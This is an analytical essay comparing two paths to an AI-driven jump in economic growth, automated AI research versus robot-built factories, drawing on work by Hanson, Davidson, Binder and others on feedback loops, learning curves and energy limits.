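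But larger models may need larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu get the opposite result from the same 27 observations when they count the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its biggest models, instead of raw computing power. The elasticity is then about zero, which means extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

The second estimate is particularly weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company, in every year, used a third as much computing for research as for training. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of large experiments never changed. The ratio is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%.

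Davidson expects r to be between −0.2 and 0, higher than most estimates from other industries. Those estimates typically come from cases where the ratio of workers to equipment changed about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it many thousandfold. In studies over longer periods, labour also replaces capital more easily, perhaps because firms have time to reorganise. AI researchers that think very fast might reorganise their work in days. The studies also cover only the effect of adding workers, whereas an explosion would bring smarter ones too. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

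With more efficient algorithms, experiments also need less compute, so AI researchers could run more of them on the same chips. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative, and that the number of these stays fixed. Davidson answers that companies have been able to run fewer and fewer such experiments over the past decade, yet progress hasn't slowed.

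A reader of Davidson's post also argues from history that computing and research labour are not poor substitutes. Computing for AI experiments has grown about a hundred-million-fold since 2012, while research labour has grown perhaps a thousand- to ten-thousandfold. If they were poor substitutes, labour should by now be so scarce that additional chips are nearly worthless, but companies are buying more chips than ever. Davidson accepts this as an objection to the simple formula, but finds it less convincing if the scarce input is the number of large experiments, because that number hasn't grown much.

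In Patel's interview, Tamay Besiroglu, who worked with Erdil at Epoch AI, gives evidence that computing matters. Important discoveries tend to come from the companies with the most chips, and many of these discoveries, including the transformer design behind today's language models, were ways of using chips better. Patel objects that OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind with much less computing. Erdil replies that he would expect this if either input can hold back progress, because a badly run laboratory wastes its chips. He and Besiroglu both say the data are poor, since no one has multiplied the number of researchers while holding the number of chips fixed.

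Davidson puts the chance of a very large intelligence explosion at 10–40%. He means one in which better software achieves, within a year and without more hardware, what would otherwise take at least 100,000 times as much computing power for training. The wide range seems justified. The evidence gives good reason to expect that a large supply of AI researchers would at first make progress several times faster, but it can't show whether the speed-up would last.

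Companies can also buy more chips with the money that AI earns elsewhere, which Cunningham and colleagues treat as a second, slower feedback loop. Erdil told Patel that he finds an explosion much more plausible once hardware and data from real use are growing as well. But such an explosion requires AI to be doing a lot of ordinary work already, so it fits the order Erdil expects better than one in which research is automated first.

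### Would the AI be good at anything else?

Success at AI research might not make AI good at other work. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful elsewhere in the economy. Only the narrow abilities feed back into AI research. Software efficiency could therefore grow explosively while AI's ability to run a hospital hardly changed.

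Reed thinks something like this is likely. In his view, AI gets good at what it can practise, and AI companies have no way to let it practise most work. He suspects that no AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. Claude can write a good strategy guide to the board game Dominion but plays it rather badly, because writing advice is a different task from winning. Reed also cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice tasks for AI. It describes an engineer spending a week on a task that corrects a single weakness in a leading model.

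Reed argues that even if better algorithms let AI learn from far fewer examples, as people do, this won't help when there are no examples at all. Practising in simulations would also be difficult, because an AI in a data centre would have to judge whether a simulated election campaign was realistic before it had ever run a real one. What voters or customers want may not be settled until somebody offers them a real choice, so some of the data can't exist in advance.

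Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. An isolated AI would keep improving its test scores while its ability outside the laboratory lagged further behind. Reed concludes that AI will have to work throughout the economy before it can become superintelligent across many fields.

The strongest reply is that an AI that came out of an intelligence explosion might know little about chemistry but could learn it extremely quickly on the job. Davidson makes this argument in the discussion below his post. Thousands of copies can pool their experience, so within a year AI could gather more of it than a human expert does in a lifetime. Another participant answers that a sense of which experiments are worth doing goes out of date as a field advances, and that updating it takes laboratories, robots or people with headsets. Reed doubts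 that anyone could develop such a fast learner without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

Davidson's reply seems right for fields where experiments are quick and cheap. Reed's argument is more convincing where each attempt takes months, as in drug trials or building power stations, because a thousand copies of an AI can't make one trial finish sooner. But Reed doesn't argue that AI research will be hard to automate. If he is right, AI research could be automated first and still not produce machines that can replace most workers until those machines had spent years working alongside people.

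### How much AI research did AI do in 2026?

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. According to Tadepalli, the company divided its model research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the staff time spent on each, and rated how far AI had automated them. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and outsiders can't check the list of tasks because the company has published only totals.

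If the 26% no longer took human time and the staff moved to the other 74%, they would have about 35% more time for each remaining task. Research would then speed up by 35% at most if doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another. Tadepalli's model allows some of this substitution, and for the same 26% it gives a maximum of about 2.2 times the original speed, even with unlimited AI labour. This calculation leaves out the help that Claude gives with the rest of the work, but it fits Anthropic's finding of no sustained twofold acceleration.

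By the same calculation, the maximum in Tadepalli's model would rise to about 6 if AI did half the work and to more than 300 if it did 90%. We can therefore infer little about the effect of automating the last quarter of the work from the effect of automating the first.

OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI itself measured whether it had met this goal. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. A system that needs that much help could still be useful, but it couldn't replace the people who supervise it.

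Independent evidence is much scarcer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to generalise from, but they fit the view that AI is better at carrying out research than at judging its quality.

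Test results are similarly uneven. Cunningham and colleagues report that leading models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but still fail most complex debugging problems. This unevenness could produce a short spurt of progress instead of an explosion. For example, if training a model had two equally expensive steps and AI could improve only one, even making that step free would only halve the total cost.

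Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how strong the feedback loop is now. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number, and estimate that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They calculate that progress would sustain itself if each point raised research productivity by at least 15%, because a doubling of efficiency would then roughly double productivity. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency raises productivity by only about 50%, which is too little to sustain an acceleration.

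Both numbers are uncertain. The 15% threshold corresponds to a return to research of about one. If the return were 1.89, as estimated for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and the loop would already be strong enough. This comparison is approximate because the two studies measure research input slightly differently. The 9% depends on what AI companies and their employees say about their own productivity. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic reported about fourfold gains for one of its models. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that doesn't necessarily mean they made more discoveries.

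Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the feedback is getting stronger, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder, and finds that improvements can start to reinforce each other before any acceleration becomes visible. Rapid progress can also have other causes, such as companies buying more chips. To tell whether progress is reinforcing itself, outsiders would need to know how quickly software efficiency is growing inside AI companies and how much computing goes to AI researchers. Companies have published no figures for the second.

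## How does the order change the case for a growth jump driven by intelligence?

If an intelligence explosion came after labour from factories, smarter AI could try out its ideas in an economy that was already multiplying its own chips, power stations and laboratories. An earlier explosion would have to start with today's factories and human manual labour.

### Would growth jump a second time?

Hanson raises a doubt about the first case at the end of *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*. Even once machines are at least as smart as people, he finds it "far from obvious" that feedback among them would cause another of the rare big jumps in growth. He gives no new argument for this, so he is presumably relying on the rarity of jumps, since labour from factories would already have caused the next one that the historical pattern predicts.

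But the same pattern predicts another change soon afterwards. In Hanson's May 2000 fit, output doubled 8.9 times while hunting dominated and 7.6 times while farming did. At one doubling a month, that many doublings would take eight or nine months, which is probably why he expects the new era to last only about a year. He doesn't say what would end it. Growth could jump again, or it could slow because the economy had reached some limit.

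In Hanson's fit, the farming economy grew about 246 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy grew about 144 times as fast as the farming economy. The table applies these speed-ups to an economy that already makes its own workers, to show how fast it would grow if a second jump were as large as the earlier ones.

| Doubling time before the second jump | After a 144-fold speed-up | After a 246-fold speed-up |
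|---|---|---|
| One year | 2.5 days | 1.5 days |
| One month | 5 hours | 3 hours |

The blog post's rounder figures make industry only 67 times as fast as farming, which would give doubling times of five and a half days or eleven hours. All of these speeds are extraordinary. To double every two and a half days, an economy would have to be producing fast enough to replace everything it owns, including its mines, ports and power stations, in less than four days.

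### How fast could physical production multiply?

Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate how fast robots could ever double in number. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are probably too simple to build a modern economy's machines, even with an AI directing them. Fruit flies have brains and can double in days. Rats, which are stronger and cleverer, take about six weeks in good conditions. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robots might eventually double in days or weeks, but no faster.

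The comparison with animals probably overstates how fast robots could multiply. A rat colony that doubles in six weeks has a supply of grain and didn't have to plough the field or build the barn, whereas robots would have to do the equivalent of both.

Binder takes more of this supporting work into account in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, where he asks how fast an energy system could copy itself. His main measure is the energy payback time, the time a power source takes to produce as much energy as it took to build. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its energy payback time is ten days. Even if all of that energy went into making more panels, the number of panels could grow by only about 10% a day and would take about a week to double. An economy that ran on these panels couldn't keep growing faster than that.

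With today's technology, the power sector of an all-electric American economy running on solar would take about 1.6 years to recoup everything that goes into it. Binder designs a much lighter system. Its panels are plastic films, like the sheets farmers spread over soil, with light-absorbing layers half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Robots roll them out on the ground and fix them with steel staples. The panels only have to last a year instead of the usual twenty-five, because a fast-growing economy will have built many times as many by then.

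With batteries for the night and power lines 1,000 kilometres long, this system takes about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to build it. The factories that make it also take energy to build, and materials spend time in smelters and on building sites. When Binder includes these, the shortest doubling time is 16 days. Across four versions of the design, with and without batteries and long power lines, the shortest doubling time stays between about ten days and a month, even if every delivery between factories takes up to twelve days.

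Better technology couldn't shorten these times indefinitely. The laws of thermodynamics set a minimum amount of energy for separating iron or aluminium from its ore, and the best plants already use only about twice that. Binder can't rule out an economy based on nanotechnology, with machines built on a molecular scale, doubling its energy supply in several days, but only if it did everything locally, without long power lines. He also warns that vehicles, robots and chips have longer supply chains than solar panels and might multiply more slowly.

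These limits leave little room for a second jump as large as the earlier ones. Going from one doubling a year to one every ten to thirty days would be a speed-up of 12 to 36 times, well short of 144. If Hanson is right that labour from factories would already bring monthly doubling, intelligence could then speed up the growth of physical production at most about threefold.

Land would run short too. By Binder's figures, the world now uses about 18 terawatts of power, and solar panels covering all the land on Earth would produce about 6,000 terawatts. Reaching that level would take a little over eight doublings, about as many as output went through in the hunting era or the farming era. If energy use kept pace with output, one more era with that many doublings would cover the continents with panels. Nuclear power, floating panels or more efficient use of energy could add a few more doublings.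 Similarly, Hanson wrote in 2000 that an economy in the next growth mode would very probably reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades.

Output that consists of computing could avoid some of these limits. If a better algorithm halves the computing that an AI lawyer needs, the same chips can run twice as many lawyers without more solar panels. Hanson's historical series measures output by the number of people it could support at a subsistence income. If software people counted, an economy of emulated brains could double on this measure just by halving the computing that each emulation needs. A second jump as large as the earlier ones could still happen in software, but probably not in steel, houses or electricity.

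### Why smarter AI would matter more in an economy that makes its workers

Technology affects growth differently once factories can make workers. In today's economy, if a burst of inventions doubled what people could make with the same equipment, output would double, then rise to about 2.7 times its old level as firms added equipment. Growth would then return to its former rate, because the number of workers would still limit it.

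In an economy that makes its own workers, the same inventions would raise the growth rate permanently, because they would increase the output of the factories that make factories. If such an economy doubles every year, reinvests everything and loses a tenth of its capital to wear each year, then doubling its productivity shortens the doubling time to about five and a half months. An intelligence explosion that came second would therefore have a much clearer effect on growth than one that came first. This is a good reason to expect some further acceleration after labour from factories arrives, even if growth can't jump 144-fold.

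Labour from factories would also make an intelligence explosion more likely by easing the shortage of chips. In the formula where research depends on both chips and researchers, doubling the chip supply doubles the maximum speed of progress, however poorly the two substitute for each other. If unlimited researchers could at first speed up progress only fivefold, doubling the chip supply three times would raise that limit to fortyfold.

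More chips could keep progress going even when the software feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. Suppose that each doubling of all the research done so far produces only half a doubling in software efficiency. With a fixed number of chips, progress would gradually slow. But if the number of chips doubles every year, efficiency can double every year too. Twice as many chips, each running twice as many AI researchers, would do four times as much research. That is two doublings of research, which is just enough to double efficiency again.

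This would be steady growth, not an explosion. With a return of 0.83, the estimate for computer chess, efficiency would double almost five times a year as long as the chip supply kept doubling and experiments didn't hold back the research.

Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These odds are judgements supported only by qualitative explanations. The chip production loop has the best odds and depends most on factories, so labour from factories would strengthen it more directly than it would strengthen the software loop.

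But chip production might not keep up with the rest of the economy. In a discussion of Binder's *AI Industrial Takeoff, Part 1*, one commenter suspects that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year would be difficult with current technology, and that this could be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital. The commenter still thinks this is unlikely to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion. If chips doubled every two years while everything else doubled every year, labour from factories would help AI research less than the calculation above suggests.

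Robots would also make more experiments possible. An AI in a data centre can't find out whether a new alloy cracks or a new drug works unless somebody tests it. Davidson and Hadshar expect some technologies to speed up only after the industrial explosion has begun, because progress in them depends on physical equipment for experiments. Robots could build and staff a thousand laboratories. A two-year drug trial would take just as long, but a thousand different trials could run at once.

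### If the intelligence explosion comes first

Davidson and Hadshar expect physical growth to begin later than the intelligence explosion, because physical tasks are harder to automate. They also expect physical growth to accelerate more slowly, because building a complex factory takes longer than training a new AI system.

They divide physical growth after an intelligence explosion into three stages: AI-directed human labour, then robot factories, then nanotechnology.

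In the first stage, AI makes human manual workers more productive. Davidson and Hadshar base their estimate of a tenfold gain in output on three guesses. Live advice could make the average worker about twice as productive, close to today's best workers. Better planning could make the average firm about three times as productive, close to today's best firms. And the number of manual workers could double, as people whose desk jobs AI had taken over moved into physical work. Multiplying these gives a factor of twelve, which they round down to ten.

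A tenfold gain looks too high. The first two factors overlap, since the best firms are good partly because they employ good workers. Machinery also limits the gain. Even with an excellent AI supervisor, a crew couldn't make ten times as much steel with the same blast furnace. In Binder's calculations, running every plant every hour of the week only a little more than doubles the economy's maximum growth rate, which suggests that existing equipment could produce roughly twice as much. The rest of the gain would have to wait for new equipment.

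Even so, output could grow very fast for a while at this stage. A tenfold rise over five years would mean growth of about 58% a year, and over twenty years about 12% a year. Either rate would be far faster than the world economy has ever grown, and people would still be doing the manual work. An intelligence explosion could therefore cause a growth surge before labour from factories arrives, a possibility that Hanson's order leaves out. But the surge would end once workers and firms were about as productive as they could get, because the number of people would still be fixed. By Hanson's standard, it would be a large rise in output rather than a new growth mode.

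### How learning could speed up the robots

Robot factories would take over in the second stage. Davidson and Hadshar expect groups of factories in which some machines make parts for others, so that the whole group can reproduce without any single robot having to copy itself. The first robots might be humanoid, because most existing equipment is designed for people, but later ones would probably have whatever shape suited the job. People would keep the tasks they were still relatively good at until robots were better at all of them.

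The robot population might double about once a year at first, then faster as robots became cheaper to make. For many products, costs fall by a fairly regular proportion each time production doubles, a pattern called a learning curve. Davidson and Hadshar collect estimates of how many doublings of production it takes to halve the cost. These range from 1 to 2.5 in hardware industries, 1 to 10 in chemicals and 2 to 10 in energy. The investment firm ARK Invest estimates 1 for robots but does not publish its data. One estimate for the whole economy is 3. Computer chips are an extreme exception, at 0.2.

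Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If three doublings halve the cost, each doubling takes about 79% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three would take about 9.5, 7.5 and 6 months. The table shows how long it would take to get from yearly to monthly doubling.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time until robots double monthly | Growth in the number of robots by then |
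|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 years | 12-fold |
| 3 | 4.4 years | about 1,700-fold |
| 5 | 7.1 years | about 250,000-fold |

Hanson expects the economy to go from present growth rates to monthly doubling within five years. The middle row is close to this, but its timeline starts only once robot factories can run themselves.

The learning curve for robots has limited importance, because robots and data centres together make up only about 2% of output in Binder's automated economy. Steel, buildings, machine tools and power stations would have to become cheaper too. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that a type of capital with a slower learning curve could hold back the rest. The figure of three for the whole economy is therefore a better guide than the figure of one for robots. It comes from Bloom and colleagues' work on how ideas get harder to find, so it depends on continued research as well as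 practice in factories.

Learning curves can also give absurd results when extended very far. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 100 trillion humanoid robots, a billion times the number built by 2025. Extending the learning curves to that number gives doubling times of a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on the curve. No factory could copy itself in a second, so they base the maximum speed on the comparison with animals.

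In the third stage, very small machines would do much of the building. Small things can generally reproduce faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface for their weight and can take in materials more quickly. If an intelligence explosion led to nanotechnology early on, the second stage might be short or not happen at all. Nobody has shown that this is possible, and tiny machines would still need energy. Binder's estimate of several days for an economy that does everything locally is an optimistic limit for nanotechnology.

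An intelligence explosion could also improve the robots before anyone built them in large numbers. AI could design factories with fewer parts and shorter building times, so the first doubling might take less than a year. How much less depends on how much AI can learn from simulations and existing factories without trying out its designs. A mistake in a self-copying factory's design might only become obvious after the factory tries to copy itself.

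### When research and production feed each other

In both orders, one feedback loop starts before the other, but the two could also strengthen each other from the beginning. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) presents a growth model with several kinds of research, in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. For example, better software can help engineers design better chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers who improve software. As in earlier models of this kind, ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

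The model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, discoveries in one field speed up research in another. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and the extra output pays for more research. If the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate keeps rising. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* says explosive growth requires each dollar spent on running AI to end up adding more than a dollar to output.

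Two loops that are too weak separately can meet this condition together. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each dollar spent on AI produces 60 cents of extra output directly and another 50 cents through better technology. With only the direct effect, reinvesting the 60 cents would produce 36 cents, then 22 cents, and the gains would fade. The technological effect alone would fade in the same way. With both effects, each dollar produces $1.10, reinvesting that produces $1.21, and the gains keep growing.

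The simple growth formula shows what this means for the order. Let *a* be the exponent on capital and *b* the same kind of exponent for research, and suppose that machines do the research and that spending on it grows in line with output. Growth then keeps accelerating if

a + b > 1

In the United States, *a* is about 0.3 and Bloom and colleagues' estimate makes *b* about a third, so the sum is well below one. If machines could do half of people's current production work, *a* would rise to 0.65 and the sum to 0.98, which is almost enough. Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold of about 0.68 follows from the same condition. So if AI has already automated research, explosive growth may require machines to do only about half of the remaining work, while Hanson's definition requires them to replace almost all workers. This result holds only if machines can make up for missing people fairly easily. If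 the other half of the work included essential tasks, the shortage of people would still limit growth.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. If AI fully automates software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. Automating so little of the other work is probably enough because the estimated returns to software research are much higher than those to research in general.

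The six years are hard to take literally. In Binder's model of the build-out, American electricity output takes about six years just to quadruple on current working hours, even though machines can do all the work from the first day. An economy with far less automation couldn't come close to infinite output in that time. When a model produces a singularity, its date is better read as the date by which something the model leaves out, such as the supply of power, must have slowed growth.

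Davidson and colleagues also find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. But most people who expect slow growth think the last tasks will take a long time. Cunningham and colleagues list an empirical estimate of the acceleration condition with economic feedback as future work, so the condition is clearer than the evidence that the economy meets it. Still, the model weakens the idea that one loop has to finish before the other can matter. A small amount of automation outside AI research could make an intelligence explosion in software much more important for growth, and AI research could make further automation easier.

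### More capable AI without more output

An intelligence explosion is a jump in what AI can do, while Hanson's growth modes describe how much the economy produces. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* covers progress in AI capabilities, a "technology explosion" and an industrial explosion under separate headings, which is useful because any of the three could get well ahead of the others.

AI capability could jump before economic growth does. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that the first AI systems able to do all of AI development might produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, without additional computing power. The number of factories, houses and power stations would barely change in those months. National output might show little more than a boom in AI services, and Hanson's data would not yet show a new growth mode.

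Even unlimited intelligence might not raise output much if people still had to do all the manual work. Manual work now takes 46% of Americans' working hours. If AI did everything else for free, and all American workers moved into manual work without getting any better at it, the economy could produce only about 2.2 times as much as before. This is close to the doubling that Davidson and Hadshar expect from having more manual workers. The rest of their tenfold gain comes from AI making those workers and their firms more productive, but people could resist these changes or take years to accept them.

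Output could also jump without AI becoming smarter than people, since Binder's yearly doubling needs neither new technology nor AI that improves itself. AI researchers might then think progress had stalled, even while construction was growing rapidly.

These differences also affect how to judge Hanson's forecast. If AI surpassed every scientist before any robot could fix a sink, that would refute the claim that an intelligence explosion has to wait for labour from factories, but not the claim that such labour will cause the next great jump in economic growth. To refute the second claim, output would have to start growing much faster, and keep doing so, while people still did most of the work.

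### Which loop would deserve the credit?

If both loops eventually run, it may be hard to say which of them caused the growth. One way to divide the credit is to ask what would happen without each. Labour from factories would then get more of the credit, because in Trammell and Korinek's review, automated production raises growth much more reliably than automated research does. The economy might still double every year without machine researchers, but it might have only a long run of good inventions if there were no machine workers.

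The answer is less one-sided if growth goes on to reach Hanson's pace of doubling every month. Machine workers using existing production methods might be enough to cut the economy's doubling time from fifteen years to one, a fifteenfold speed-up. Cutting it from one year to one month, a further twelvefold speed-up, would need much better technology. The two steps are almost the same size in proportional terms, so machine workers would explain about half of the acceleration and better technology the other half.

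An intelligence explosion wouldn't account for all of that second half. Some of the improvement would come from experience in building robots and factories, and some from having many AI researchers, who might be no smarter than the people they replaced. The explosion's contribution is only the improvement beyond what these would have achieved without it. In the slower rows of the learning-curve table, that contribution could shorten the wait for monthly doubling from seven years to two.

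An intelligence explosion could also be the reason the jump happens when it does. Suppose that ordinary engineering would have produced a good general-purpose robot in 2055, and an intelligence explosion produces one in 2035. Robots and factories would still do the work that makes the economy grow, but the growth would start twenty years earlier. Hanson's argument is about what makes fast growth possible, while people who expect an intelligence explosion first often care more about what sets it off, so both could be right about the same event.

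Growth after the jump would give some further evidence. If output settled into doubling about once a year, with little change in production methods, that would fit Hanson's account of machine workers and a constant growth rate. If the doubling time kept shrinking while people reinvested the same share of output, better technology would have to be the cause. Economists could then check whether the improvements came from, for example, experience on the factory floor or AI designs that no human engineer could have produced.
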